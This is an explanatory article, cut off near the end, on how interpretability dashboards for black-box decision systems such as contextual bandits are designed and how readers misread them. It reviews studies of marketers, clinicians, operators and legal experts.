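# Interpretability interfaces for black-box decision systems: how they are built and whether practitioners read them correctly

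## The systems, the people who run them and the charts they read

An interpretability interface is a screen of metrics, charts and text meant to help people understand an automated decision system. Such a system is software that selects an action or produces a score used to make a decision about a person or case. Examples include programs that score loan applicants, estimate a patient's risk for a doctor, or choose the special offer a player sees on opening a mobile game.

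The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its June 2025 version, explains which systems fall under the country's rules for federal departments. The directive covers software that decides on its own and software that only gives a score, a summary or a recommendation to an officer who makes the final decision. The software need not involve artificial intelligence. Hand-written rules count if they replace or assist an officer's judgment, but a program that merely applies a legal age limit does not.

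Many of these systems contain a black-box model, meaning one whose users cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for people to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. American courts were using one such model, COMPAS, in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone would be arrested again. COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, and its score depends on more than 130 factors. Rudin thinks that adding an explanation afterwards is the wrong remedy. A list of three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, and anyone can read it. The argument is strongest for data like this, which has a modest number of meaningful columns. Staff at an organisation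 that has already bought or built a black box still need some way to see what it is doing.

### Three kinds of reader

The data scientist who builds the system wants to find its faults and improve it. The practitioner runs it, oversees it or acts on its output as part of a job: a marketer choosing which offers go in, a doctor reading a risk score, an auditor checking for bias. The person the decision is about may never see the system. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, want explanations to help that person understand the decision, contest it and learn what to change to get a different result next time.

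These people differ a good deal in what they already know. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field where the system is used, and rate doctors and bankers the other way round. They rate auditors in the middle on both, and patients and customers low on both. The ratings are coarse, and one person can hold two roles, such as a developer who audits a model. Still, the ratings show why a display that suits its builder may fail a practitioner. Many explanation methods began as tools for developers to inspect their own models, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) points out, and it is often unclear whether they suit anyone else.

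### A contextual bandit, from scratch

Suppose a mobile game company wants players to spend more and can charge $0.99, $2.99 or $9.99 for a pack of coins. A price that suits a newcomer may not suit someone who buys every week, so the price that wins an experiment may not be the best one for every player. A contextual bandit picks one of several options for each person, using recorded facts about that person, and learns from the results. The options are called arms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to spend money to find out which one pays best.

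One round follows the sequence that *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) sets out for choosing news stories. A player opens the shop. The system reads the context fields, which are the recorded facts available to it, here perhaps country, device and whether the player has ever bought anything. It estimates from earlier rounds what such a player will spend at each price, then chooses an arm. The player buys or leaves. The system records the amount spent, called the reward, and updates its estimates.

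The rule that gives the probability of choosing each arm for each kind of person is the policy. With invented numbers and a single context field, it could look like this:

| Kind of player | $0.99 | $2.99 | $9.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has never bought | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Has bought before | 3% | 3% | 94% |

*Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) uses π(a, x) for the policy's probability of choosing arm a given context x. Here, π($0.99, never bought) = 0.94.

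The 3% entries come from exploration, in which the system sometimes shows an offer it does not currently rate best in order to gather data on it. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, sends a small share of traffic, ε, to offers picked at random and the rest to the offer with the highest estimate. With ε at 9% and three offers, each offer gets 3% of traffic at random, and the leading offer also gets the remaining 91%. Exploration is necessary because, as Li and colleagues stress, the system gets no feedback on offers it did not choose. A player who saw the $0.99 offer leaves no record of what they would have done at $9.99. Without exploration, a price that did badly in its first week through bad luck might never be tried again.

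The baseline arm is the option everyone would get if the company switched the system off. If the coins cost $2.99 before the company introduced the bandit, $2.99 is the baseline. The obvious test of the bandit is whether players spend more than they would have if everyone had seen that price.

Bandits of this kind have been in commercial use for years. Li and colleagues' algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context when tested on logs of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a bandit that personalised part of a fantasy-sports catalogue for over six million users.

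The people in charge of such systems are usually not statisticians. In *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024) describe a dashboard they built for these users and tried on three marketing professionals. According to the paper, users have to decide whether to keep the bandit in production, whether to add or remove arms, and whether the context fields distinguish players well enough to be useful. The paper also says a bandit is harder to interpret than an ordinary predictive model because the logs hold results only for the offers that players saw, there are several arms to explain instead of one output, and exploration means the system does not always pick the arm it rates best. When a marketer sees a regular buyer get the $0.99 offer, the cause may be exploration rather than a fault.

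### Four displays

A counterfactual metric estimates what part of a system is worth by comparing the system's results with the estimated results of an altered system that nobody ran. Maher and colleagues use a version called value gain, which is the system's value with a given part minus its estimated value without that part. On their dashboard, an entry of +0.17 beside the $0.99 offer means that the bandit earns 17 cents more per player because it can make that offer. The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data logged under one policy to estimate how another would have performed.

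A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a single case to get a different result. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though several different changes may lead to a different result. The bank can state one without revealing the inside of its model. The counterfactual metric is different because it estimates the results of an altered system over many people, whereas the explanation changes the facts about one person and leaves the system as it is.

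A contribution chart shows what raised or lowered a result, and by how much. Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 20% and this applicant's at 35%. The bars might show low income adding 10 points, missed payments adding 8 and a long-held job subtracting 3. The average prediction, here 20%, is called the base value. The bars often show SHAP values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the base value among the inputs. Each input's SHAP value is the change it makes when added to the model, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. A contribution chart can also show the effect of each part of a system, such as each context field in the bandit.

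A radar chart shows an overall pattern by placing values at distances from a centre, along axes or segments arranged in a circle. Usually each axis carries one quantity and a line joins the points into a star. In Maher and colleagues' chart for their bandit, each segment is instead an arm, and each dot is one combination of context fields, placed in the segment of the arm with the best expected result for players with that combination. The further a dot is from the centre, the larger that arm's estimated advantage over the original offer.

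### One decision or the whole system

Researchers call an explanation of a single prediction local and a description of a model's overall behaviour global. The £45,000 statement is local, while a figure for how much the bandit earns over the baseline is global. Contribution charts come in both forms, which can confuse readers. Low income may have the longest bar in one applicant's chart but matter little across all the bank's applicants.

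Dhar and colleagues match global methods to developers and auditors, and local methods to the practitioners who act on single cases and the people those cases concern. This division doesn't fit some jobs. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of a doctor with a risk-scoring tool, who wants an overview of the system when first learning to use it and the reasons for a patient's score when treating that patient. The marketer who runs the price offers may never look at an individual player and needs the global view almost all the time.

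### What counts as reading a display correctly

Correct reading has three levels, and the +0.17 beside the $0.99 offer can illustrate all of them.

Extracting a value means finding the right number: the row for $0.99, the column for expected benefit, +0.17.

The next level is saying what the number means and what it is compared with. Here it means 17 cents more per player than the same bandit would have earned without the $0.99 offer. It is neither a comparison with the baseline price nor the amount players paid.

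At the last level, readers draw only the conclusions that the display supports. They can conclude that, on the estimate shown, removing the offer would have cost the company money over the period in the logs. They can't tell from the entry how a $1.49 offer would do. They also can't tell whether the 17 cents could be due to chance, unless the display also gives a margin of error or something else to judge it by.

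These levels adapt Curcio's 1987 scheme for the graphs children read at school. *A Framework for Assessing Knowledge and Learning in Statistics (K-8)* (Friel, Bright and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the scheme with questions about the lengths of pupils' names: how many pupils have 12 letters (reading the data), how many have more than 12 (reading between the data), and how many letters a new pupil would probably have (reading beyond the data). For an interface used at work, reading between the data has to include the comparison, since a counterfactual metric means nothing without one, and reading beyond the data has to include knowing when to stop extrapolating.

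Even people who read graphs well can fail to recognise when a graph doesn't support a conclusion. Soler Wenglein, Heidenreich and Friederichs (2025), in *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students*, analysed a 13-question test that 449 students took in 2017. The students scored 98.2% on reading the data and 89.0% on reading between the data. One question showed two line charts of psoriasis patients with no scale on the vertical axis and asked which treatment produced the larger decrease in the percentage of sick patients. Only 48.3% gave the correct answer, "can't say". They did better on the other questions that went beyond the data, so the difficulty may lie in declining to draw a conclusion, though one question is not enough to establish this.

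People tend to remember a graph's shape better than its labels and scales. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (Tsai, Hahn and Siegler, 2026) reports experiments in which American and Chinese 12-year-olds and adults looked at a graph for 15 seconds and then judged whether a second graph conveyed the same information. When the first graph was no longer in view, every group detected changes in shape more than 85% of the time. The American children detected changes in labels or scales only 36% of the time, and the other groups between 54% and 61%. A reader who remembers a rising line but forgets what the axis measured has lost most of the graph's meaning. Practice does not reliably fix such problems. *Curriculum-Based Measurement progress data* reports that teachers struggle with the graphs that track their pupils' progress, and that their years of experience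 with those graphs are unrelated to how well they understand them.

People can also answer a question about a chart correctly while misreading the chart. Friel and colleagues showed pupils a plot in which each cross represented a box of raisins and sat above the number of raisins in that box. When asked whether all the boxes held the same number, 97% of the pupils correctly said no. But only about 28% of the sixth graders reasoned from both the numbers on the axis and the crosses above them. Others seem to have mistaken the number of crosses for the data.

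Studies often measure objective comprehension, which is how many questions with known answers a reader gets right about a display, and subjective understanding, which is how well readers say they understand it. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (Varona, Bonilla and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 374 papers, found that most existing tests of chart reading focus on reading and interpreting what a chart shows. Few tests require people to spot what is misleading.

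### Misread charts and charts that misdescribe the model

The display may be wrong about the model, though everything so far has assumed it is right. An explanation of a black box is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and it can match the black box's predictions while using different inputs. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, someone could read a chart of ProPublica's model correctly at all three levels and still form a false belief about COMPAS.

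An explanation is unfaithful when it describes the model inaccurately. A misreading occurs when the chart is accurate but the reader misunderstands it. Researchers find misreadings by questioning readers, whereas they can check faithfulness without readers by comparing the explanation with the model. A better label or some training may correct a misreading, but relabelling a chart does not fix a wrong calculation. Rudin notes that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is still wrong in 10% of cases. A practitioner looking at a single case cannot tell whether it is one of them. Both unfaithful explanations and misreadings can make it harder for people to notice the system's mistakes, and so contribute to overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong.

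A faithful explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. Readers who take the explanation as a fact about the world are misreading it, though the error is easy to mistake for unfaithfulness in the explanation. Wachter and colleagues say that their counterfactual explanations do not depend on knowing what causes what. The statement that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan can be true of the bank's model even if income has no bearing on whether people repay.

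## A dashboard tested on three marketing professionals

Maher and colleagues built their dashboard at Metica, a London company that sells contextual bandits to game studios. It was already in commercial use when they presented it at a workshop on recommender systems in October 2024. All six authors worked for Metica, so they had a stake in the interface they were judging. In *Enhanced Optimization*, a post on the company's website, Maher (2024) recommends bandits to studios whose A/B tests have failed to find a winner, and ends by offering readers a call with Metica. (An A/B test shows different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the results.) Still, the paper reports the dashboard's worst failure in detail and attributes it to the design. That finding is easier to trust than the favourable ones, since the authors had little to gain from it.

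### The page from top to bottom

The authors assumed their readers could follow a dashboard of numbers but knew no statistics. The dashboard first shows the bandit as a whole, then its parts.

The top of the dashboard shows three figures. The authors consider the first the most important. It is labeled "uplift vs original offer" and gives the percentage by which the bandit beats the baseline arm on dollars spent. The dashboard estimates this figure from the logs, because running simpler systems alongside the real one would take traffic away from it and might give some players worse offers. The other two figures, the number of players so far and the average amount each has spent, come directly from the records.

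The next part of the page is a table with one row for each arm, labeled a "variant". The "dollars spent" column shows an estimate of what players would spend on average if all of them saw that arm, with a range beside it. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the estimates for different players, so it measures variation among players rather than uncertainty about the average. For example, the average for one price might be 80 cents and the range 5 cents to $2.10. Ten times as much data would make the 80 cents more reliable but might not change the range. Anyone used to A/B tests, where a range beside an average is usually a margin of error, could easily misread this one.

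The "expected benefit" column holds the value gain for each arm, such as the +0.17 beside the $0.99 offer. The last column, "winner frequency", gives the share of contexts in which the bandit showed that arm.

The radar chart comes next and shows one dot for each combination of context fields, placed in the segment for that combination's best arm. A segment with many dots therefore doesn't necessarily contain many players. A bar chart beside it shows the value gain for each context field, which is how much using that field, such as a player's country, increases the bandit's reward.

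### What the interviewees understood

Maher and colleagues interviewed three marketing professionals who would use such a page to make decisions at work. All three had long experience with A/B tests but little with contextual bandits. Each interview lasted 45 minutes and began with a short explanation of how bandits work. The interviewees then explored the page on their own, and whenever they focused on a component, the interviewer asked what they thought it meant. The interviewer also tested their understanding by asking how the bandit was doing compared with the default experience, when it should stop, which variants were best and worst, and whether they would change any variants or the context fields. All three saw the same page with the same numbers, so the study does not compare it with another design.

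All three quickly understood the figures at the top. They also understood the "dollars spent" column, though the paper doesn't say whether anyone explained what its range meant. Understanding "winner frequency" took some prompting.

None of the three interviewees could define "expected benefit", even after extensive prompting. The metric compares the full bandit with the same bandit without one variant's arm. All three correctly said that it expressed a variant's value relative to something, and each first suggested the baseline. That is a natural guess for someone used to A/B tests, which usually compare every option with a control. They then correctly ruled out the baseline because its own benefit was not zero, as it would have been if the baseline were compared with itself.

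All three professionals found the radar chart daunting at first but soon understood what its dots and segments represented. Two correctly explained how the chart placed the dots, and all three worked out how to judge the variants from it. One called the chart pretty but possibly superficial.

The paper's account of the interviews mentions the bar chart of context fields only in the answers to the knowledge questions, not in the free exploration. Two interviewees used the chart for those questions. The third ignored it and relied on experience of how players behave in different countries.

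All three asked for information about the statistical significance of the results, two wanted the number of observations behind each figure, and one wanted filters to look at parts of the data.

### Keeping the bandit on one number

All three professionals said yes when asked whether the bandit was beating the default experience and whether they would let it keep running. They based both answers only on the uplift figure, which had no margin of error.

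These same people had asked about significance, so they knew what was missing when they answered. An interview may encourage this, since people tend to answer a direct question from what is on the screen, whereas at work they might have asked an analyst first. But a dashboard for people who know no statistics is supposed to work without an analyst's help.

An uplift over the original offer also doesn't show where the gain comes from. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), at the online marketplace Thumbtack, illustrate a related problem in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*. They simulated logs in which five arms had slightly different success rates but the best arm was the same for every user, so personalising could gain nothing. A contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6% because it had learned to favour the better arms, but it had no advantage over the best single arm.

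Metica's figure uses the original offer as its comparison instead of random choice, but the same doubt applies. If $9.99 earns more than the original price from every kind of player, a bandit that has learned this will show a sizeable uplift, even though the studio could earn the same amount by switching the bandit off and charging everyone $9.99. Readers can check for this roughly by comparing the average amount players have actually spent, shown at the top of the page, with the highest average in the "dollars spent" column, which estimates what one arm would earn if everyone saw it. The check is imperfect because it compares a recorded number with an estimate. None of the three marketing professionals made this comparison.

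A margin of error would have helped, but it can also mislead. Lee and colleagues tested estimation methods on about 10,000 logged impressions from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, already knowing that the click rate they were estimating was 0.420%. A method that relies on a model's predictions gave a 95% interval of 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the correct rate. Methods that reweight the logged results gave intervals that contained it but were about twenty times as wide, so they would have looked less precise on a dashboard.

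### Ranking arms with an undefined number

All the interviewees identified the worse variants and chose $2.99 and $9.99 as the best set. They used winner frequency, the radar chart and expected benefit, with no clear preference for any of the three. Nobody tried to say which of the two best prices was better, though the table had relevant figures.

People could rank arms with a number they couldn't define because ranking only requires knowing that more is better, and the other displays supported the same ranking. The definition matters when someone has to act on the number. A marketer who reads +0.17 as a comparison with the original offer could conclude that charging everyone $0.99 would bring in 17 cents more per player than before. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it includes the effect of the bandit choosing which players see that price.

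The column is most useful for deciding whether to remove an arm, and relying on the interviewees' ranking for that decision could do harm. The $0.99 offer was outside their best set, but the dashboard estimates that dropping it would lose the studio 17 cents per player. Maher and colleagues asked whether the interviewees would change the variants, but their published results give only the ranking. The study therefore shows that the three could agree on an order, but not whether they would have made a sensible change.

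### Whether a short bar is a reason to drop a field

The two interviewees who used the bar chart reasoned that removing poorly performing context fields would improve the bandit, by simplifying it or avoiding an opportunity cost. A bar near zero does not support this. If players spend $1.00 on average with or without a field, its bar is zero and dropping the field would not raise spending. A negative bar would suggest that dropping the field raises spending, as when the bandit earns $1.00 with it and an estimated $1.02 without it. Even then, the chart gave no way to tell whether the two-cent difference was more than noise.

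Removing the field might still be wise for other reasons. Microsoft's *Evaluate feature importances*, a help page for its Personalizer bandit service, describes a similar calculation in which the service ignores one field at a time, reruns the model on past logs and measures the difference. A low score can mean that the field was rarely present, hardly varied, took too many distinct values or arrived in the wrong format. For some of these faults, it is better to repair the field than to remove it. Microsoft suggests considering removal once the reader has ruled these faults out, and says that removing the field can speed up training and may improve performance, though "this isn't guaranteed". The scores run from 0 to 100, so a harmful field can't be identified by a negative score.

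Maher (2025), in *Beyond A/B Testing*, advises studios to match the number of fields to the number of players, since a hundred fields for ten players a day would only add noise. For a small game, then, the two interviewees could have been right, but because of the size of the audience rather than the length of a bar. Maher also warns against redundant fields such as gross and net spending. Either could have a short bar because the other carries the same information, so a marketer who dropped both because their bars were short might do real damage.

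The third interviewee's knowledge of countries may have been useful, depending on whether it covered which offer works best in each country or only how much people there spend. Tanković and Šajina (2025) note in their review of contextual bandits, *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits*, that the most valuable fields help to tell which arm is best for whom, rather than merely predict a high reward. Suppose Americans spend more than Brazilians at every price, but $2.99 is the best price in both countries. Country then predicts spending well but doesn't help in choosing an offer. Someone with years of experience in both markets could know very well that Americans spend more and still be wrong about how useful the country field is to the bandit.

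### The five principles

Maher and colleagues concluded that careful presentation can let people without technical training manage a complex system. They drew five principles: feel free to use technical tools, use clear non-technical language, order information deliberately, put results in context, and help people make decisions.

The interviews most strongly support putting results in context. All three interviewees asked for statistical significance without being prompted, and the authors acknowledge that their page lacked it. They did not test whether a margin of error would have changed anyone's decision.

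The interviews also support using clear language. Everyone understood "uplift vs original offer" and nobody understood "expected benefit", a name the authors chose partly because "expectation" is a statistical term for an average. They blame the label, but the comparison is also harder to grasp. Uplift compares the bandit with something players used to see, whereas expected benefit compares it with a bandit that never existed, which the reader has to imagine. Extensive prompting didn't help, which suggests that the idea itself was part of the difficulty. A heading such as "loss per player if you remove this offer" would at least state the comparison, but it would need to be tested in another round of interviews.

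The case for technical tools rests on the lack of objections to the metrics, and the authors say that interviewees "trusted and accepted" what they saw. The uplift figure supports this case, since everyone understood it even though it is hard to calculate. Expected benefit does not, because people who accept a number they can't define are in a poor position to notice when it is wrong. A design team should probably treat their lack of objections as a warning.

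The authors say the interviewees could take in the radar chart because they had seen simpler results first. This is plausible but untested, since all three saw the same page in the same arrangement. A test would have required showing some people the radar chart first, or on its own.

The last principle, helping people decide, also includes giving the same information in complementary forms. The interviewees did combine several displays when ranking variants, and Maher and colleagues report that interviewees praised this practical approach most. But they used a single figure to decide whether to keep the bandit, and two of them drew a conclusion about context fields that the chart didn't support. Maher and colleagues count the task questions as successfully answered, which is fair for the ranking but generous for the rest.

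### Other bandit dashboards

As of December 2026, Metica does not appear to have published a second study or a test of a renamed column. The 2024 paper says that no comparable interface for contextual bandits was publicly available. That claim looks too strong, because Microsoft's Personalizer had its own report on context fields. Personalizer stopped accepting new set-ups in September 2023, and Microsoft set its retirement for 1 October 2026.

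Optimizely, a company that sells software for website experiments, now documents a page with a similar purpose to Metica's. Optimizely's *Contextual Bandit Results page* explains that improvement is measured against a holdback group of real visitors who don't get the personalised experience. This comparison is easier to grasp than one with an imaginary bandit. In the example given, 7.93% of sessions with one variation led to the desired click, against 6.93% in the holdback group. But the bandit chooses who sees each variation, so if it sends one to keen shoppers, they may account for part of the gap.

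The page also ranks visitor attributes by their weight in the model's decisions, whereas Metica's bars are in dollars. In June 2026 Optimizely described an expanded version that lists particular attribute values under each variation. In *Contextual bandits*, Sy (2026) gives the example of a credit card whose row might list ages 21–30 and incomes of $30,000–$45,000, and says this shows the customer "precisely who responded". Neither Optimizely's guide nor Sy describes a margin of error for these results, or any test of whether marketers read them correctly.

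GrowthBook, another maker of experiment software, supplies much of what Metica's interviewees asked for, but for a simpler bandit that looks for one best option for everybody. GrowthBook's *Understanding Bandit Results* describes a table that shows the number of users for each variation and the average result with a 95% credible interval. Given the model and the data, the true average has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. GrowthBook marks a variation as the winner when it has a 95% probability of being the best. It also warns that comparisons between variations in a bandit may be biased.

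*TS-Insight* (Vares, Durant and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source dashboard for developers of bandits that use Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random plausible success rate for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. One view explains a single choice. At step 228 of an example run, it shows that the system chose arm 7 over arm 8, which had the best average, because arm 7's draw was higher. A marketer puzzled by an odd offer could use an explanation like that, but the tool does not cover contextual bandits, and Vares and colleagues left formal user studies to later work. Tanković and Šajina's prototype for retail offers relies less on charts. It stores how the model's weights for each customer change over time and passes them to a large language model, which describes the customer's preferences in words. Marketers can read this description without decoding column headings,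 but they have to trust that it matches the weights.

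## Choosing the readers, the content and the order of the page

Metica's page displayed plenty of information, but its three interviewees used a single figure with no margin of error to decide whether to keep the bandit. A design team can guard against this by starting from the reader's decisions instead of the available metrics. The team names the reader, lists the decisions that person has the authority to make, turns each into a question, and keeps only the displays that help answer those questions.

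### From a decision to a display

The manager in charge of coin prices at the mobile game company can stop the bandit, remove a price or ask for an audit. "Is the bandit working?" is too vague a question for deciding whether to stop it. If the bandit costs $2,000 a month to run and 50,000 players open the shop each month, it has to earn at least 4 cents more per player each month than the best single price would in order to pay for itself. If the estimated gain is 6 cents, with a margin of error running from 2 to 10, the data don't yet show whether it does, and the sensible choice may be to wait another month. Showing only the 6-cent estimate on the page would make the decision look easier than it is.

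The same reasoning gives a question for each of the other decisions:

| Decision | Question | What the page has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the bandit | Does it earn at least 4 cents more per player than the best single price? | The estimated gain, its margin of error and the 4-cent threshold |
| Remove a price | How much would the company lose per player without it? | The estimated loss for each price, with its margin of error |
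| Ask for an audit | Do some groups of players get higher prices for reasons the manager couldn't defend? | The average price offered to each group, with the number of players in it |

Much of Metica's dashboard would fail this test for this manager. Winner frequency shows how often the bandit offers a price, but that isn't enough to decide whether to remove the price, because one that only 5% of players see may earn a lot from them. The bars for context fields matter to the data scientist, who can change the fields. The radar chart may help a marketer design offers, but none of the manager's three decisions depends on it. All of these could go on pages for other readers.

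### Readers with different questions

When people are asked to list what they need, they may leave out things they do by habit. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) also watched people work, spending an hour with each of ten control-room operators on shift at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. These operators try to keep the amount of lignin left in the pulp close to a target. When it drifts, they first plot related sensor readings from the past eight hours. If that doesn't reveal the cause, they look back weeks, months or a year for a similar episode and see what worked then.

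The team built a dashboard around this habit. It finds five past episodes in which the lignin value stayed within the target range, and lets operators plot past and current sensor readings on one chart. Bars show how much weight the forecasting model gives each sensor. Five operators tried the dashboard, and nearly all used the comparison chart heavily. They also asked for more context, such as the time of each past episode and any outside events that affected it, so they could judge how similar it was to the current situation. The prototype had some sensor names wrong, so the trial is better evidence of what operators look for than of how well they would read a finished page.

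Data scientists start from other questions. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, asked nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners what they would want to ask a model. The answers came down to six questions, which the team illustrated with a model that predicts house prices:

- Why does this house have this price?
- What distinguishes these houses and their prices?
- What would happen to the price with an extra bedroom?
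- Which other houses are similar?
- Where is the model likely to be wrong?
- Which features matter most overall?

Gamut is the test interface they built to answer such questions. Its model makes a prediction by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so a line chart can show a feature's whole effect. In one example, two houses have nearly the same predicted price, $190,606 and $188,620, but the quality rating adds $22,295 to the first and takes $14,340 from the second. Twelve professional data scientists used the interface for about an hour and a half each, thinking aloud as they answered the team's questions and some of their own. They wanted to understand models for different reasons, including debugging them, learning about the data and explaining results to other people. In their conference slides on the study, Drucker, Head and colleagues (2019) warn that the participants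 were also eager to rationalise the explanations they saw, so technical training evidently doesn't prevent this.

Both the operators and the data scientists wanted to see similar cases, but for different purposes. An operator wants a past episode that suggests what to do next, so its date and circumstances matter. A data scientist checking a prediction may need only the features and the price.

Legal experts may have a question that the usual charts can't answer. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to judge explanations of refused loans as if they were a bank's in-house adviser. The law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. All nine saw a chart of SHAP values averaged over many applicants,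 and each also saw two of three kinds of explanation for a single refusal.

The experts found the averaged chart of little use because it showed nothing about the individual customer, and one thought a user would need training to read it. They preferred explanations of the single case, but several found the SHAP charts for these confusing too, and some suggested plain text instead. They were divided on whether a SHAP chart for a single case would help a customer contest the refusal, but largely agreed that it was inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. The chart shows which inputs moved the score, but a lawyer also needs to know whether the bank was allowed to use them, which a SHAP chart can't show however it is drawn.

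### How much detail each reader wants

Two people in the same job may want different amounts of explanation. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. They conclude that junior clinicians need explanations more than senior ones do. This is plausible, but only two of the fourteen participants raised the point, and only three were juniors. Ten of the participants wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate or blood pressure. A patient's length of stay was less useful to them, because clinicians already know that long stays are risky.

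The interviewees also looked at two cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons, or a different order of reasons, for the same alert. The disagreement didn't trouble them much, provided the alert was accurate. But both alerts were correct, so we can't tell from the interviews how these clinicians would respond to persuasive reasons for a false alarm. Hohman and colleagues cite an earlier study that gives some cause for worry, because the fraud-detection experts in it didn't notice when explanations disagreed and were eager to trust whichever one they got.

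*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten novices with ten machine-learning experts on software that trains models without programming. Participants produced and interpreted three kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts, and 80% to 100% of them completed each task. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while experts were more likely to find them incomplete, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. It also doesn't show that novices need less detail, since they may be less able to see what is missing.

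Readers' preferences can differ from what the people who build the page expect. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, surveyed 23 people connected with a BMW system that suggests how much the company should pay towards a customer's repair as a goodwill gesture. The researchers had expected managers and auditors to want an overview of the system, but every group preferred to look at specific cases. BMW funded the work and employed two of the researchers.

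That preference makes sense for goodwill requests, which BMW's staff assess one at a time. It would be a poor guide for the manager of the coin prices, because ten players' purchases, however well explained, can't show whether the bandit earns 4 cents more per player than a fixed price. Individual cases could still help that manager spot something odd enough to justify an audit. The reader's decision has to determine what goes on the page, and people's preferences can then guide how to present it.

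### Summary first, with detail on request

Because readers differ, many designers put a short summary at the top and show the rest only on request. Seven of the fourteen clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. In Zhang and colleagues' dashboard, operators can click a button to see a short description of each explanation, or move the mouse over a line or bar to see exact values.

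People may never find what the designers of an interface have hidden. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a dashboard for nurses and doctors. The team began with four healthcare workers in Slovenia, who found an existing display of SHAP values too complex. They wanted to see only the factors that substantially raise a patient's risk, in simple charts and text that they could also show to patients. The team then built a clickable mock-up and interviewed eleven healthcare professionals as they used it.

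All eleven could say what the patient's risk was and why the system rated it high. But six couldn't tell whether the mock-up could show what would happen if the patient's blood sugar fell below 6. It could, and the team attributes many of the failures to the difficulty of discovering which parts were interactive. Five couldn't say how the patient compared with others. Some had trouble with the charts showing how values were distributed across all patients, and one asked what the peak meant.

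For the next version, the team added icons to mark the interactive parts and short descriptions that appeared on hovering. It also moved the recommendations to a more prominent place. An online study then put the new version in front of 45 healthcare workers and 51 people with diabetes:

| Task | Healthcare workers correct | Patients correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge the current risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
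| Suggest how to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the system rates the risk high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare the patient with recommended values and with other patients | 73% | 65% |

The first study had different participants and somewhat different questions, so these figures can't show how much the redesign helped. The comparison remained the hardest task, partly because some people looked in the wrong place. Most of the healthcare workers used a summary panel that showed where the patient stood among all the others. The nine who gave wrong answers instead opened patients' records one after another and compared them by hand, although the information they needed was already on the page.

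Every healthcare worker suggested a correct way to lower the risk, but 31% didn't sufficiently justify it using the page. Some professionals in the earlier interviews had relied on what they already knew about diabetes. A nurse who recommends a better diet for high blood sugar may be right without having read the explanation.

Showing information in sequence may matter less than making it easy to find. Abarca and colleagues showed half their participants the three explanations one at a time and the other half all three together, and satisfaction didn't differ significantly. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. A cautious design would keep everything a decision requires visible, including the margin of error, and use clicks only for background.

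### Letting readers change the inputs

An interactive page lets readers change something and see what happens, while a static page shows results that its designers chose. According to Drucker and colleagues, the data scientists who tried Gamut relied on interactivity so heavily that they couldn't imagine a version without it.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, measured the benefit for non-experts. They recruited 202 online workers in the United States and analysed the answers of the 199 who passed an attention check. The algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change an applicant's grades or test scores and see the new decision, while others browsed a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a "white-box" bar chart of how the applicant's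 weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the rest saw only inputs and decisions. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

Everyone then answered twelve questions about the algorithm. Most people would guess that better grades improve an applicant's chances, even if they had learned nothing from the interface. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

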